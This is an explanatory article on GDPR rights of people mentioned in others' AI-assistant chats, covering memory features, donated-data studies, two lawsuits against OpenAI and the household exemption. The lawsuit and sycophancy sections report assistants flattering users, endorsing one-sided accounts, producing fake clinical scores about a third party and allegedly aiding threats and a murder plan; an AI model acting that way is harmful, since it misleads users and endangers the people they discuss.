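# Rights of non-users over what AI assistants store about them

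## What happens when a user tells an assistant about someone else?

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are chat programs that run on large language models, which produce text in reply to a user's messages. People ask them for advice about work, health, money and relationships, and it is hard to do that without mentioning someone else, such as a former partner, a sister, a manager or a neighbour. Since 2024 the companies have also given their assistants memory, which is information kept from one conversation for use in later ones. Much of it is about the user, but some is about people the user mentioned. Anyone mentioned in another person's conversation counts as a non-user here, even if they also have an account.

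The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied in the European Union since May 2018, sets the rules for what organisations may do with information about people. Its rights belong to the person the information is about, so nobody needs an account to have them. Using these rights is harder for a non-user, who did not supply the information, usually does not know that it exists, and may think it is false.

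### From a message to a memory

Suppose a woman called Anna writes to an assistant: "My ex Ben drinks, and I'm fairly sure he stole money from me when he moved out. Should I confront him?" Her message goes to the provider's servers, where software adds it to the model's context, which is the text the model receives when it produces an answer. The context also contains the provider's instructions, the earlier messages in the conversation and anything the software has retrieved from memory. It doesn't contain Ben's side of the story, and the model has no way to get it, so the model bases its answer on Anna's account.

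The message and the reply then go into the chat log in Anna's account. The log keeps her exact words, including "fairly sure", along with a date in March.

The assistant's memory holds a second, rewritten copy of what Anna said. During the chat or some time afterwards, a model condenses what looks useful for later and saves, in this case, "Ben is an alcoholic who stole from the user". That sentence is a stored claim, meaning a statement about a non-user that came from a user and that the assistant keeps. It leaves out that this is Anna's account, when she gave it, and that she had doubts. Without the date, a bad winter can look like a permanent condition. The wording is also stronger than Anna's, because she wrote that Ben drinks and the note contains something close to a diagnosis.

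In October Anna asks for help with an email to Ben about the deposit on their old flat. She doesn't mention drinking or theft. The software searches for relevant memories, finds the note with Ben's name in it, and places it in the new context, perhaps next to "User lives in Utrecht" and "User prefers short answers". The format doesn't mark the note as an accusation. The model may write a colder email than it otherwise would, and Anna may never learn that the note was the reason.

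Depending on Anna's settings, the provider may also train later models on the text. Automated systems check chats for breaches of the usage rules, and human reviewers read some of the chats.

### Memory in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini

OpenAI has changed its memory design twice. With the saved memories it launched in April 2024, the model wrote separate notes during a conversation in response to strong cues such as "remember". In April 2025 the company added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that draws on many past chats to write an up-to-date description of the user. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, an announcement of 4 June 2026, introduced a much stronger version that can do this without the list of notes. Some users can still switch back to the list.

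With the old notes, Anna could open the list, find the sentence about Ben and delete it. She now gets a memory summary that she can correct, but OpenAI's help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, calls it a high-level view that may omit details. She could find no mention of Ben in the summary and still get answers that draw on the March chat. She can also select "Don't mention this again", which makes references to a subject rarer but deletes nothing. One of the sample instructions in the June announcement is "don't bring up Stan again", which leaves the chats about Stan in place. To remove the claim about Ben properly, Anna has to delete the saved memory, the entry in the summary, the chat, and any file that repeats it. If she has linked her Gmail account, memory can also draw on emails that Ben wrote.

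OpenAI judges the new system on whether it carries useful context forward, follows the user's preferences and stays current. To stay current, the system updates some notes as dates pass. A note that the user is going to Singapore in July becomes, after the trip, a note that the user went there. This works because a trip ends, but the system would have no similar way to detect that Ben has stopped drinking unless Anna mentioned it. None of the three aims covers whether a statement about a third person was true in the first place.

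Claude saves individual topics while the user chats, and these can include the people in the user's work and life, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives the example of a user who wants to send their manager an update and doesn't need to explain who she is or how she likes updates written.

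Anthropic also limits what Claude can store in memory. By default, Claude does not store sensitive matters such as health, religion or politics, though a user can turn that storage on. It does not store criminal history even if the user asks. These rules might cover both claims about Ben, the drinking as health and the theft as criminal history, but Anthropic describes the default in terms of the user ("your health") and does not specify whether it covers other people or whether an unproven accusation counts as criminal history. The limits apply only to memory. On paid plans Claude can also search old chats, and the March chat still contains everything Anna wrote.

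Google is more permissive about sensitive matters. Its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) says that Gemini may use sensitive information from users' chats to personalise answers when Memory is on. The setting was on by default at its British launch, according to *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK*. Gemini generates what Google calls personalised insights from the stored chats, offers eligible users a summary they can edit, and looks up old conversations on request. The non-user can be a child, as in a sample question from Google's *Find & manage your recent chats in Gemini Apps* about the gift the user had chosen for a son's classmate. Google acknowledges that it processes personal data about others that users supply, for instance to summarise an email from a named contact.

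Anna can delete the chat, but the effect depends on the product. A deleted chat normally leaves the company's systems within 30 days under Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026). Gemini deletes chats automatically after 18 months unless the user picks another period. All three companies make exceptions to these periods.

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
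|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on memory when the user deletes a chat | A separate saved memory stays | Memory entries from the chat stay | Gemini stops using that chat to personalise answers |
| Training on chats in personal accounts | If "Improve the model for everyone" is on | If the user allows it; de-identified data for up to 5 years | If "Keep activity" is on |
| Copies that can outlast deletion | Data that OpenAI needs for security, safety or legal reasons | Chats that automated systems flag: up to 2 years; the classification scores: up to 7 years | Chats that human reviewers have read: up to 3 years |
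| Chat mode that creates no memories | Temporary chat | Incognito chat | Temporary chat |

Google disconnects a chat from the user's account before outside reviewers see it. This protects Anna, but it does not by itself remove Ben's name from the text. OpenAI may also use context for limited safety purposes in rare, high-risk situations, even for users who have turned memory off. The available settings are all in Anna's account, so Ben cannot change them.

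### What researchers have found in real memories

Outsiders cannot inspect the companies' systems, so research on memory depends on users who donate their data. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Das and colleagues, 2026) studied 80 ChatGPT users, most of them in Europe and about a third in the United States, each with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use. The participants used the GDPR's right of access to get their files from OpenAI and donated them to the study. The researchers searched the files for traces of the tool that writes saved memories and matched each entry to the message that triggered it. They found 2,050 entries, from 65 of the 80 participants.

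Users had asked for 84 of these entries, or 4%, and ChatGPT wrote the other 96% without being asked. The researchers counted a message as a request if it contained words such as "remember", "save" or "store". The trigger words they list are English, while more than half of the participants lived in Europe, mainly in Germany, Italy, France and Spain, so the count may have missed some requests. Only a very large error would change the conclusion that an assistant can save a claim about Ben without Anna asking it to.

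A language model labelled 28% of the study's entries as containing personal data and 7% as containing special category data, such as data about health, religion or sex life, which the GDPR protects more strictly. It agreed with the researchers' own labels 73% of the time on a sample of 100 entries, so both figures are approximate. The 28% is also too low under the GDPR. The model was instructed to treat a language preference, for example, as non-personal because it identifies nobody, but the GDPR counts a preference stored in someone's account as personal data about the account holder. By that definition, nearly every entry would contain personal data.

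The study is less informative about other people, because Dash and colleagues asked what ChatGPT stores about its users, and their labels do not distinguish a user's name or illness from someone else's. To test accuracy, they had OpenAI's GPT-4o, which also did the labelling, rate how well each entry followed from what the user had written. It rated about 77% as directly stated or a fair paraphrase and 9% as having weak support or none, and the researchers conclude that the memories represent most conversations faithfully. But the test compares each entry only with the conversation. If Anna writes that Ben stole from her, an entry saying so would get the top rating even if Ben stole nothing.

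Some of their examples suggest that Anna's case was not inevitable. One user wrote that her body mass index classed her as obese, although she would not call herself that. The saved entry kept both the classification and her disagreement, so a memory can record who holds which view. Other entries were more like the note about Ben. For example, a request for bands like Nirvana became "User likes Nirvana."

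Garimella's blog analysis, *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, did count memories about other people. It covers a larger collection, 12,112 memories from 766 of the roughly 1,200 users who had donated their ChatGPT exports. GPT-5, an OpenAI model, labelled every memory and marked 703 (5.8%) as containing identifying information about real people other than the user. These came from 205 users, about 27%. Examples include children's names and ages, spouses' employers, coworkers' opinions of the user, and ex-partners' behaviour. Only 0.6% of all the memories showed any sign of an explicit request, an even smaller share than Dash and colleagues found.

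Garimella calls the work a first pass whose results may not be fully correct, and reports spot checks but no measured agreement between the model and human labellers. People who donate their chat histories may differ from other users. The label required identifying information, so it may have missed "User's ex is an alcoholic", even though anyone who knows Anna could identify the ex. Both studies cover individual saved memories, a format OpenAI has since moved away from, so neither measures what the background process now writes. The safest reading is that claims about non-users are a small part of what ChatGPT had saved, and that a sizeable minority of its users had at least one.

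Garimella adds that these third parties cannot request deletion. That is true of the settings menu, but too strong as a description of European law.

### The GDPR in outline

The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person. The information can be public or false, so an accusation, an opinion or a guess about Ben is personal data about him (a right to correct inaccurate data would make little sense otherwise). The record doesn't need to include his surname. The test covers any means someone could reasonably use to identify him, and Anna's identity and the rest of her chats would narrow "my ex Ben" down to one man. Garimella gives a similar example with three harmless notes: the user is from Berlin, is a senior data engineer at SAP, and has a wife, Maria, who is pregnant with their second child. With all three notes, someone could probably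 find the couple in two searches.

A data subject is the person the data are about, and one sentence can have two data subjects. For example, "Ben is an alcoholic who stole from the user" is about both Ben and the user, Anna. Each of them has rights in it.

The controller is whoever decides, alone or jointly with others, why and how to process the data. Processing covers almost anything done with data, including storing them. A processor handles data on a controller's behalf and on its instructions. Ben's requests go to the controller. For people who live in the European Economic Area or Switzerland, OpenAI's privacy policy names its Irish company, OpenAI Ireland Limited, as controller for the processing it describes. The policy does not cover content that OpenAI handles on behalf of business customers, where the customer would normally be the controller. If Anna had typed her message into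 a tool that her employer provides, Ben might have to write to the employer. The regulation may not apply to Anna herself, because the household exemption covers purely personal activity.

A controller needs a legal ground for processing personal data. Ben has not consented to the provider's processing of Anna's chats and has no contract with the provider that covers them, so the obvious candidate is legitimate interests. This ground allows processing that is necessary for a legitimate interest, unless the data subject's interests outweigh it. Information about a drinking problem also needs a further justification because health data is special category data.

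Against a controller, a data subject has the following rights, some of them with substantial exceptions:

- **Information** (Article 14): the controller must tell people when it has obtained data about them from someone else.
- **Access** (Article 15): Ben can ask whether the controller processes data about him, and get a copy.
- **Rectification** (Article 16): he can have inaccurate data corrected and incomplete data completed.
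- **Erasure** (Article 17): he can have data deleted on certain grounds.
- **Restriction** (Article 18): he can have the controller store data but largely stop using them, for example while it checks a dispute about their accuracy.
- **Portability** (Article 20): he can take data elsewhere, but only data he supplied himself, so this is no help with what Anna wrote.
- **Objection** (Article 21): he can demand, for reasons in his own situation, that processing on the ground of legitimate interests stop.
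- **Automated decisions** (Article 22): he has protection against decisions that a machine alone makes about him, if they have legal or similarly serious effects.
- **Complaint** (Article 77): he can take the matter to a data protection authority. He can also go to court.

OpenAI lists most of these rights in its European policy and lets account holders exercise some of them through their settings. For anyone who cannot use the settings, the company provides a web portal and an email address.

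## What harm can a stored account of a non-user do, and why might the user need it?

The note about Ben may only make one email colder. The harm can be much greater if a user keeps returning to the same person, shows the assistant's answers to others or acts on them. Two lawsuits against OpenAI describe this happening. Experiments on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user, help explain how an assistant could make a one-sided account worse. But some accusations are true, and the person who makes them may have good reasons to keep a record of them.

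### Doe v. OpenAI

On 9 April 2026 a San Francisco woman sued OpenAI in a California state court under the name Jane Doe. The case is about her former boyfriend, a 53-year-old entrepreneur who subscribed to ChatGPT and is not a party to the suit. *Complaint* (2026), by her lawyers at Edelson PC, sets out her allegations. Doe had not yet seen the man's chats, and she relied on his descriptions of them, documents he had sent her, emails to OpenAI on which he had copied her, and changes in his behaviour.

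The man believed he had invented a cure for sleep apnoea, and Doe alleges GPT-4o, the model he used, encouraged him. In July 2025 she urged him to stop relying on ChatGPT and see a mental health professional. He replied that ChatGPT scored him as "a level 10 in sanity".

After Doe ended the relationship, her former partner asked ChatGPT to interpret the breakup and assign blame. According to Edelson PC, ChatGPT produced dozens of reports in the style of a clinical assessment. One gave him a "Final Integrity Score" of 96% and her 26%. Another graded her on twelve dimensions, including truthfulness, and also gave her 26%, "D- equivalent". A third described her attempts to get him help as "weaponized concern". Several reports cited a nonexistent style named after the American Psychological Association.

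Doe alleges that all of this rested on the man's own account. If so, the reports distorted their source more than the note about Ben, which left out Anna's doubts. The reports added numbers and professional vocabulary that nothing in the underlying material supported. Someone who received only the report would have had trouble telling that "26%" was a former boyfriend's opinion.

He sent the reports to her family, friends, colleagues and clients. After that, OpenAI could not have recovered any of the copies by deleting the chats.

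OpenAI had several chances to notice. On 28 August 2025 it deactivated the man's account after its automated system flagged activity under the heading "Mass Casualty Weapons". It rejected his appeal the same day, then restored the account the next day and apologised. He soon wrote to the company about his missing subscription and included a link to one of the reports, which contained Doe's full name, but OpenAI's reply dealt with his login.

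Doe wrote to OpenAI herself on 13 November. She gave the man's name and email address, described a report that scored her "31.2 out of 120" (26%), and asked the company to ban him permanently. A support employee replied the next day that her complaint was "extremely serious and troubling" and that OpenAI was reviewing it. She alleges she heard nothing more.

Doe was unusually well placed to complain. She knew the reports existed because the man had sent them to her, and she could tell OpenAI which account they came from. Most non-users would know neither. But her letter reported abuse rather than making a request under data protection law, so it is weak evidence of how OpenAI would handle a request from someone like Ben.

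Over the following weeks the man left Doe threatening voicemails, and she alleges that he used ChatGPT to encode a death threat he sent to her and her family. Police arrested him in January 2026, and prosecutors charged him with four felonies involving bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. A court found him unfit to stand trial, and on 8 April it ordered his release because the state had not moved him to a mental health facility in time.

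Two days later Doe's lawyers applied for an emergency order. In Edelson PC's *Plaintiff Jane Doe’s Ex Parte Application for a Temporary Restraining Order* (2026), they asked the court to keep the man off OpenAI's products and to have the company check for new accounts, tell Doe if he tried to return, and warn anyone else the chats showed to be in danger. They also wanted OpenAI to preserve and hand over his complete chat logs.

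On 13 April Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the account suspended until a hearing on 6 May and to give the chat logs to Doe's lawyers by 17 April, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). OpenAI said it had suspended the account on 8 April, when it was first informed of the situation. Doe's lawyers say it offered to do so on 9 April. Both dates are almost five months after Doe's own letter. At the hearing OpenAI also raised the absent man's right to free speech, according to the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (2026).

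To decide on a temporary order like this, the judge weighs how likely the plaintiff is to win against the harm each side would suffer in the meantime, and does not decide whether the allegations are true. Web and news searches found no report of the 6 May hearing, so it is unclear whether the suspension continued. In its public response to the suit, reported in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*, OpenAI said it had continued to improve ChatGPT's answers in sensitive moments with the help of mental health clinicians. Doe is also seeking a ban on diagnostic-style analyses of identifiable people.

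### How much of the case is about memory?

Doe's lawyers discuss memory in only one paragraph of their account of the facts, as one of several features that they say deepened users' emotional engagement with GPT-4o. They argue that memory let the model mirror a user's beliefs over time and recall intimate details in later sessions. They do not allege that ChatGPT saved a claim about Doe as a memory, or that such a memory shaped a later report.

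In his July email, the man wrote that ChatGPT used to tell him he was "metabolically broken" and had changed its assessment after "thousands of hours of consistent, reproducible input". Memory could have contributed to that change, but so could very long chats or files he uploaded repeatedly. Most of the reports, though, would have needed only a single conversation, since he could describe the breakup and ask for a score in the same chat.

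At least one report was still available in a stored conversation when he sent OpenAI the link. The case therefore involves stored claims in the sense that OpenAI kept the accusations on its servers. It is unknown whether ChatGPT also carried them from one conversation into another, but checking the chat logs could settle this.

### Gates v. OpenAI

James Gates, a North Carolina man who survived an alleged poisoning in 2025, filed the second lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 5 November 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *'She didn’t act alone'* (2026). His central claim, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*, is that ChatGPT fuelled his estranged wife's delusions that he was abusive and planned to leave her with nothing in a divorce, and then wrote her a "personalized plan" to kill him and get away with it.

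The reports about Doe did much of their damage through the people who received them. Gates alleges a danger that came from what his wife believed and the advice she got, so no one else had to read the claims about him. A non-user in his position could have searched the internet for false claims about himself and found none.

Both cases are extreme, and most of what is known about them comes from the people suing. They show what kind of harm is possible, but not how often it happens. Doe's former boyfriend also appears to have been seriously ill, so it is unclear whether an assistant would have much effect on an ordinary user in an ordinary quarrel.

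### Do assistants take the user's side?

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng and colleagues first compared the answers of 11 models with those of humans. The models affirmed what users had done about 50% more often than humans did. Some of the test cases came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was in the wrong. The researchers chose posts in which readers had decided against the writer, and the models still endorsed the writer's behaviour about half the time.

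Having only Anna's side of the story doesn't by itself explain why a model would fail to defend Ben. The Reddit readers had the same one-sided text as the models, and they still concluded that the writer was at fault.

Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants in total. In one, people imagined themselves in a conflict and read an AI's response to it. In the other, they chatted with a model about a real conflict from their own lives. Some participants got a sycophantic model and others got one less ready to agree with them. Those with the sycophantic model were more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more likely to say they would use it again. The effects appeared across a broad range of people, not only those who might seem vulnerable.

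The researchers also looked for a reason and found that the sycophantic model's answers were less likely to mention the other person or to consider that person's point of view. Both differences were very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001), but the analysis was exploratory, so it suggests an explanation and does not establish one. The experiments also measured only what people said they would do, and some may have apologised later anyway.

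For Ben, the ratings may be the most worrying result. Anna judges the answers, and she is likely to prefer the one that leaves him out. A company that improves its assistant by following users' ratings would get no feedback from Ben. OpenAI has already had trouble with this kind of behaviour, and in April 2025 it withdrew an update to GPT-4o that it called "overly flattering or agreeable". Edelson PC uses that episode against OpenAI in the Doe case.

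None of this requires memory, but Jain and colleagues' *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) tests what happens when a model already has information about its user. The researchers collected two weeks of real conversations from 38 people. They then asked models for personal advice under several conditions, including no context, a participant's conversations, and a memory profile (a condensed description of that participant). They measured agreement sycophancy, their term for the tendency to give overly affirmative answers.

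With a memory profile in the context, agreement sycophancy rose by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. The profile had a larger effect on these three models than the conversations. For Llama 4 Scout, the conversations raised agreement sycophancy by 25%, while the profile made no significant difference. GPT 5.1 did not change significantly with either.

So memory often makes the problem worse, but the result for GPT 5.1 suggests that it doesn't have to. One possible reason a short profile matters more than the conversations behind it is that the profile is almost entirely about the user, whereas two weeks of chats are mostly about recipes, spreadsheets and other things unrelated to a quarrel.

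In a separate test on political explanations, Jain and colleagues found that two models reflected the user's views more closely only when they could accurately infer those views from the context. If that result carries over to personal matters, a stored claim such as "Ben is an alcoholic who stole from the user" could be especially influential, because a model can easily infer from it what Anna thinks of Ben.

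That is an extrapolation. The sample of 38 people is small, and newer models have replaced all five that the researchers tested. Neither team tested whether a saved accusation changes later advice about the same person, which is the step that matters most for Ben. A direct test would give a model Anna's October request about the deposit with the note, without it, and with a reworded note that says "Anna suspected in March that Ben had stolen money from her". Comparing the three emails would show how much of the harm comes from remembering the accusation and how much from storing it as a fact.

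### When the accusation is true

Now suppose Ben was violent. Anna tells the assistant in March that he pushed her against a wall, and she describes two more incidents before she moves out. She has not told her family. In October she asks for help with the email about the deposit.

An assistant that remembers nothing might suggest that Anna meet Ben at the flat to settle things. With the earlier chats or a note about them, it can suggest that she keep the exchange in writing or take someone along. Anna may not think to mention the violence when her question is about money, and with the stored account she doesn't have to describe it again to get safe advice.

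In their work on sycophancy, Cheng and colleagues treat willingness to repair a relationship as a good outcome. It probably is in most quarrels between friends or relatives, but it can be dangerous for someone leaving a violent partner. An assistant trained to bring up the other person's perspective in every conflict would be fairer to Ben in the first example, but in the second it could lead Anna to return to a violent partner.

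Anna may also need a record. Her chat log has her own words and the date she wrote them. It can't prove that Ben pushed her, but it can show that she described the incident in March, long before any dispute about money gave her a motive to invent it. The assistant's memory is much less useful for this, because a model wrote it and the date may be gone.

People often don't know at the time which details they will need. In September 2025 Doe received a screenshot from her former boyfriend that showed the titles of his chats. She did not notice at first that one was "Violence list expansion", and it later became part of her case. Someone who regularly deletes old records, or whose assistant does it for her, can lose this kind of evidence.

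An assistant is not an ideal place to keep a record of abuse, because an abuser who shares a device with the user may read the chats. An assistant with memory might also mention the violence in answer to an unrelated question while the abuser is looking at the screen. A temporary chat reduces these risks but leaves no lasting record. Even so, some people will have described the abuse only to an assistant.

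A right to remove claims could work against them. If Ben could have a claim deleted just by denying it, a violent Ben could use that right as easily as an innocent one, and would have more to gain. Even if his request failed, a reply confirming that the provider holds information about him could reveal that Anna has been talking about the violence. A notice that the provider sent on its own initiative could reveal the same thing.

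The provider cannot reliably tell the two Bens apart by reading the chats. Doe's former boyfriend told OpenAI that he had suffered "the greatest relational abuse I have ever been subjected to", which a real victim could also have written. By Gates's account, his wife sincerely believed he was abusive. If the provider asks the accused person for his version, it gets a second story from someone with just as much reason to lie.

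The non-user does not always want deletion, either. Doe wanted the man's chat logs preserved because they might show what he was planning and help her get a further protective order. If she had persuaded OpenAI in November to erase everything about her, she could have destroyed her own evidence. The man could have deleted the chats himself at any time. A non-user in her position would be better off if the assistant stopped using the accusations while the provider kept a copy. That is closer to the GDPR's right of restriction than to erasure.

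Some of the conflict between Anna and Ben depends on how the assistant words its notes. "Anna said in March that Ben pushed her" is enough to keep her from meeting him alone, and it is fairer to him than "Ben is violent". But Ben may reasonably want even the careful version deleted if he is innocent, and Anna may reasonably want to keep it if she is telling the truth. Whoever applies the law then has to weigh his interests against hers, usually without knowing which of them is right.

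## Does the household exemption cover what users say about others?

The household exemption usually keeps Anna's side of a private chat about Ben outside the GDPR. It does not cover the company that runs the assistant, and Anna can lose the exemption if she passes the claims on.

### The wording of the exemption

Article 2(2)(c) of the GDPR exempts processing "by a natural person in the course of a purely personal or household activity". A natural person is a human being, as opposed to a company or a public body.

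The recitals in the GDPR's preamble help courts interpret its articles but do not create rules of their own. gdpr-info.eu's *Recital 18 Not Applicable to Personal or Household Activities* says that a purely personal or household activity has "no connection to a professional or commercial activity". It lists correspondence, keeping addresses, and related social networking and online activity as possible examples. It also says that the GDPR still applies to "controllers or processors which provide the means for processing personal data" for these activities.

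The exemption is older than the GDPR and comes from the 1995 Data Protection Directive. Van de Sloot (2023), in *Home is where the heart is*, finds two reasons for it in the European Commission's original 1990 proposal. The Commission thought that private use of data was unlikely to invade anyone's privacy, and it saw household activities as part of the private life that the law was meant to protect. Its example was a personal electronic diary. Anna's chat log is much like one, except that a company stores it and a model gives advice based on it.

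### Four judgments on the exemption

National courts can ask the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) how to interpret EU law, and its answers bind them. Four of its judgments set most of the exemption's limits. All four interpret the 1995 directive, but the exemption's wording has not changed. Van Mil and Quintais (2022), in *A Matter of (Joint) control?*, conclude that the judgments are still relevant because the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), made up of the national data protection authorities, uses the same criteria under the GDPR.

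The first judgment is about Bodil Lindqvist, who helped prepare people for Communion in a Swedish parish and made web pages on her home computer in 1998. According to the CJEU press release *Judgment of the Court in Case C-101/01* (2003), the pages described Lindqvist and 18 colleagues in mildly humorous terms. They included hobbies, phone numbers and the news that one colleague had injured her foot and was working part-time. Lindqvist was fined 4,000 kronor (about €450).

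The exemption did not protect Lindqvist. In a passage quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, the CJEU limited it to activities in the course of private or family life, which excluded publishing data on the internet for "an indefinite number of people". It made no difference that she was a volunteer and earned nothing from the pages. The court also treated the foot injury as health data, which suggests it would treat a remark about Ben's drinking the same way.

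The CJEU's *František Ryneš v Úřad pro ochranu osobních údajů* (2014) is about a Czech man whose family had suffered attacks by unknown people for several years. He fixed a camera to his house, and it filmed his entrance, the public footpath and the entrance of the house opposite. When someone broke a window, the recording made it possible to identify two suspects. One of them asked the Czech data protection office whether the camera was lawful, and the office found that Ryneš had broken the law. The CJEU held that the household exemption did not apply to him because the camera covered public space, even partially, and was therefore "directed outwards from the private setting" of the person using it.

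Other parts of the judgment are more helpful to Anna. The CJEU accepted that letters and address books are purely personal even if they "incidentally" concern other people's private lives. It also pointed out that someone without the exemption may still have a lawful reason to process data, such as protecting their family's property, health and life.

The case closest to an assistant's memory is the CJEU's *Tietosuojavaltuutettu v Jehovan todistajat* (2018). Jehovah's Witnesses in Finland took notes about people they visited, including their names, addresses, religious beliefs and family circumstances. The notes were a memory aid for later visits, and the people in them had not agreed to this or known about it. The CJEU held that the preachers were not exempt, because preaching is directed at people outside the preacher's private circle and because the preachers had passed some of the data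 to their congregations, which kept lists of people who wanted no more visits. Van de Sloot doubts the judges' claim that such a list reaches a potentially unlimited number of people.

The judgment also explains that "personal or household" refers to the activity of the person who processes the data, not that of the person the data is about. Anna's chat therefore doesn't lose the exemption just because it is about Ben's private life.

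In the CJEU's *Sergejs Buivids* (2019), a Latvian man filmed police officers while he was giving a statement at a police station, then posted the video on YouTube to expose what he considered unlawful conduct. The household exemption did not cover him because he had not restricted access to the video. The CJEU added that data protection law applies even to a single recording and protects police officers on duty as much as anyone else. Buivids could still try to rely on a separate rule for journalism, although he was not a professional journalist.

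The reasoning about public space is hard to apply to written text. SCL's *Buivids*, a commentary from the Society for Computers and Law, argues that the judges in the Ryneš case confused what Ryneš filmed with why he filmed it. Van de Sloot compares a camera that happens to film a neighbour on her way to work with an email that describes in detail how she limped past after an operation. The exemption doesn't cover the camera but seems to cover the email. If the exemption depended on where people got their information, Anna could lose it by mentioning that she had seen Ben drunk in the street.

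Regulators have not gone that far. The EDPB accepts, for example, that a tourist may film a holiday and show the video to friends and family. According to van Mil and Quintais, the EDPB looks at the whole situation, including the relationship between the two people, the scale and frequency of the processing, and the harm it might do.

### Five situations

If Anna keeps the chat to herself, she is probably exempt, because she is asking for advice about her own former relationship. According to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *What is the household exemption?*, the exemption covers data that an individual keeps for personal, family or household affairs, as long as there is no professional or commercial use and the data do not become public. One could object that a long chat about Ben concerns him more than "incidentally", a word the CJEU did not explain. But people have always written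 to friends about their former partners, and a strict reading would exclude much of the correspondence that the exemption is supposed to protect.

Anna might also share the chat through a link. Sending it to her sister is much like forwarding a letter, whereas posting it on a public forum is what Lindqvist and Buivids did. The case is harder if she sends the link only to her sister but anyone who obtains it can open it. In the Jehovah's Witnesses case, the CJEU asked whether the purpose was to reach an unrestricted number of people, which favours Anna. In Buivids, the court stressed that Buivids had not restricted access, which counts against her. Van Mil and Quintais note that it remains unclear how realistic the risk of access by others has to be. A link that only named people can open would avoid the problem.

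Suppose instead that Anna asks the assistant for a report on Ben's character and sends it to his employer. The exemption is easier to argue for because there is only one recipient and a letter is correspondence. But she is trying to influence Ben's working life, which goes well beyond getting advice about her own. Van de Sloot reports that the Advocate General who advised the judges in Ryneš thought personal activities should not significantly impinge on the personal sphere of others. That opinion is not binding, but the EDPB also considers harm. Anna would probably lose the exemption for sending the report, though none of the four judgments is about a single private letter.

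Under European law, Jane Doe's former boyfriend would have an even weaker claim to the exemption, because he sent his reports to so many people. Sending information can still be lawful without the exemption. If Ben had threatened people at work, Anna might have a legitimate interest in warning his employer, much as Ryneš had one in protecting his home.

If Ben is on Anna's team and she asks the assistant to draft his performance review, she is acting professionally and is not exempt, even if she writes it at home in her personal account. The exemption also doesn't cover a manager who keeps notes on staff. A private question about how to cope with a difficult manager is harder to classify. While the GDPR was being drafted, the national regulators objected that the phrase about a "connection" with professional activity was too broad. Van de Sloot recounts their example of someone who blogs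 about working in a flower shop and mentions customers and colleagues. The regulators thought this should not necessarily fall outside the exemption, but the legislators kept the phrase. Even so, an employee who wants help with stress at work probably has a good claim to the exemption.

The last situation involves an agent, an assistant that can carry out tasks by itself. Zhang and Zhu (2026), in *Memory as cookies?*, give the example of OpenClaw, which can send emails and manage calendars. Suppose Anna tells an agent to get her deposit back, and it finds the old note in its memory and writes to the landlord that Ben stole from her. If Anna had written this herself, it would probably be private correspondence about her former home. But she never asked for the accusation and may not have seen it. In all four judgments someone had decided what to write, film or publish, so they do not settle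 whether the accusation is part of Anna's activity. If it isn't, the company whose software included it is the more obvious candidate for responsibility.

When Anna is exempt, Ben cannot use his GDPR rights against her. He may still have a claim under other laws, such as those on defamation or harassment.

### Why the exemption does not pass to the provider

The exemption covers only natural persons, so OpenAI Ireland Limited, as a company, cannot use it for its own processing. Running an assistant is also a commercial activity. Anna uses the chat to get advice about her life, while the provider uses it to operate a service and perhaps also to train models. The GDPR can therefore apply to the provider's processing of a sentence about Ben even if it does not apply to Anna's processing of the same sentence.

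Recital 18 supports this result. Van de Sloot attributes its sentence about those who provide the means for household processing to the regulators, who had insisted that one person's exemption should not affect the duties of others. The sentence does not settle whether a provider is a controller or only a processor. That depends on the provider's own role, and the CJEU's Russmedia judgment about online advertisements is also relevant.

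### Is Anna a controller?

An individual can be a controller, so someone could argue that Anna is one because she decides why and how to process the data about Ben. Moerel and Storm, in *Data subjects as controllers*, consider it unfair to treat users as controllers. They are responding to a 2024 discussion paper in which Hamburg's data protection authority argued that language models do not store personal data. The authority concluded that whoever deploys a chatbot, rather than the provider of the model, should answer requests about its input and output.

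Moerel and Storm ask what would happen if a consumer counted as the deployer. Anna would be responsible for her chats, but the household exemption would relieve her of the resulting duties. The provider could refuse Ben's requests because it was not responsible for the chats, so he would have no one to send them to.

Moerel and Storm rely on a 2024 report by the EDPB's ChatGPT taskforce. According to the taskforce, a provider should assume that people will sooner or later enter personal data, and it cannot make users responsible through a clause in its terms and conditions. Moerel and Storm add that users have no meaningful influence over a chatbot's purposes and means, beyond choosing to use it.

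This is a good argument against relieving the provider of responsibility, but it doesn't show that a user can never be a controller. Two parties can be controllers of the same processing, with different degrees of responsibility. Anna cannot decide how a company trains its models, but she decided to accuse Ben of theft, and sending a report to his employer would also be her decision. The gap that worries Moerel and Storm also depends on treating a consumer as the deployer. When OpenAI offers ChatGPT directly to the public, it is more natural to call OpenAI the deployer.

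Van Mil and Quintais, of the University of Amsterdam, go further towards making users responsible, although they dislike the result. In one of their examples, Alice owns a Google Home speaker, and her room-mate Bob asks the speaker's voice assistant, Google Assistant, to play a song on Spotify. They conclude that Alice is a joint controller of the collection of Bob's data and its possible transmission to Spotify. In their view, she has a purpose, entertaining guests, and has chosen the means by using this assistant and leaving it on standby.

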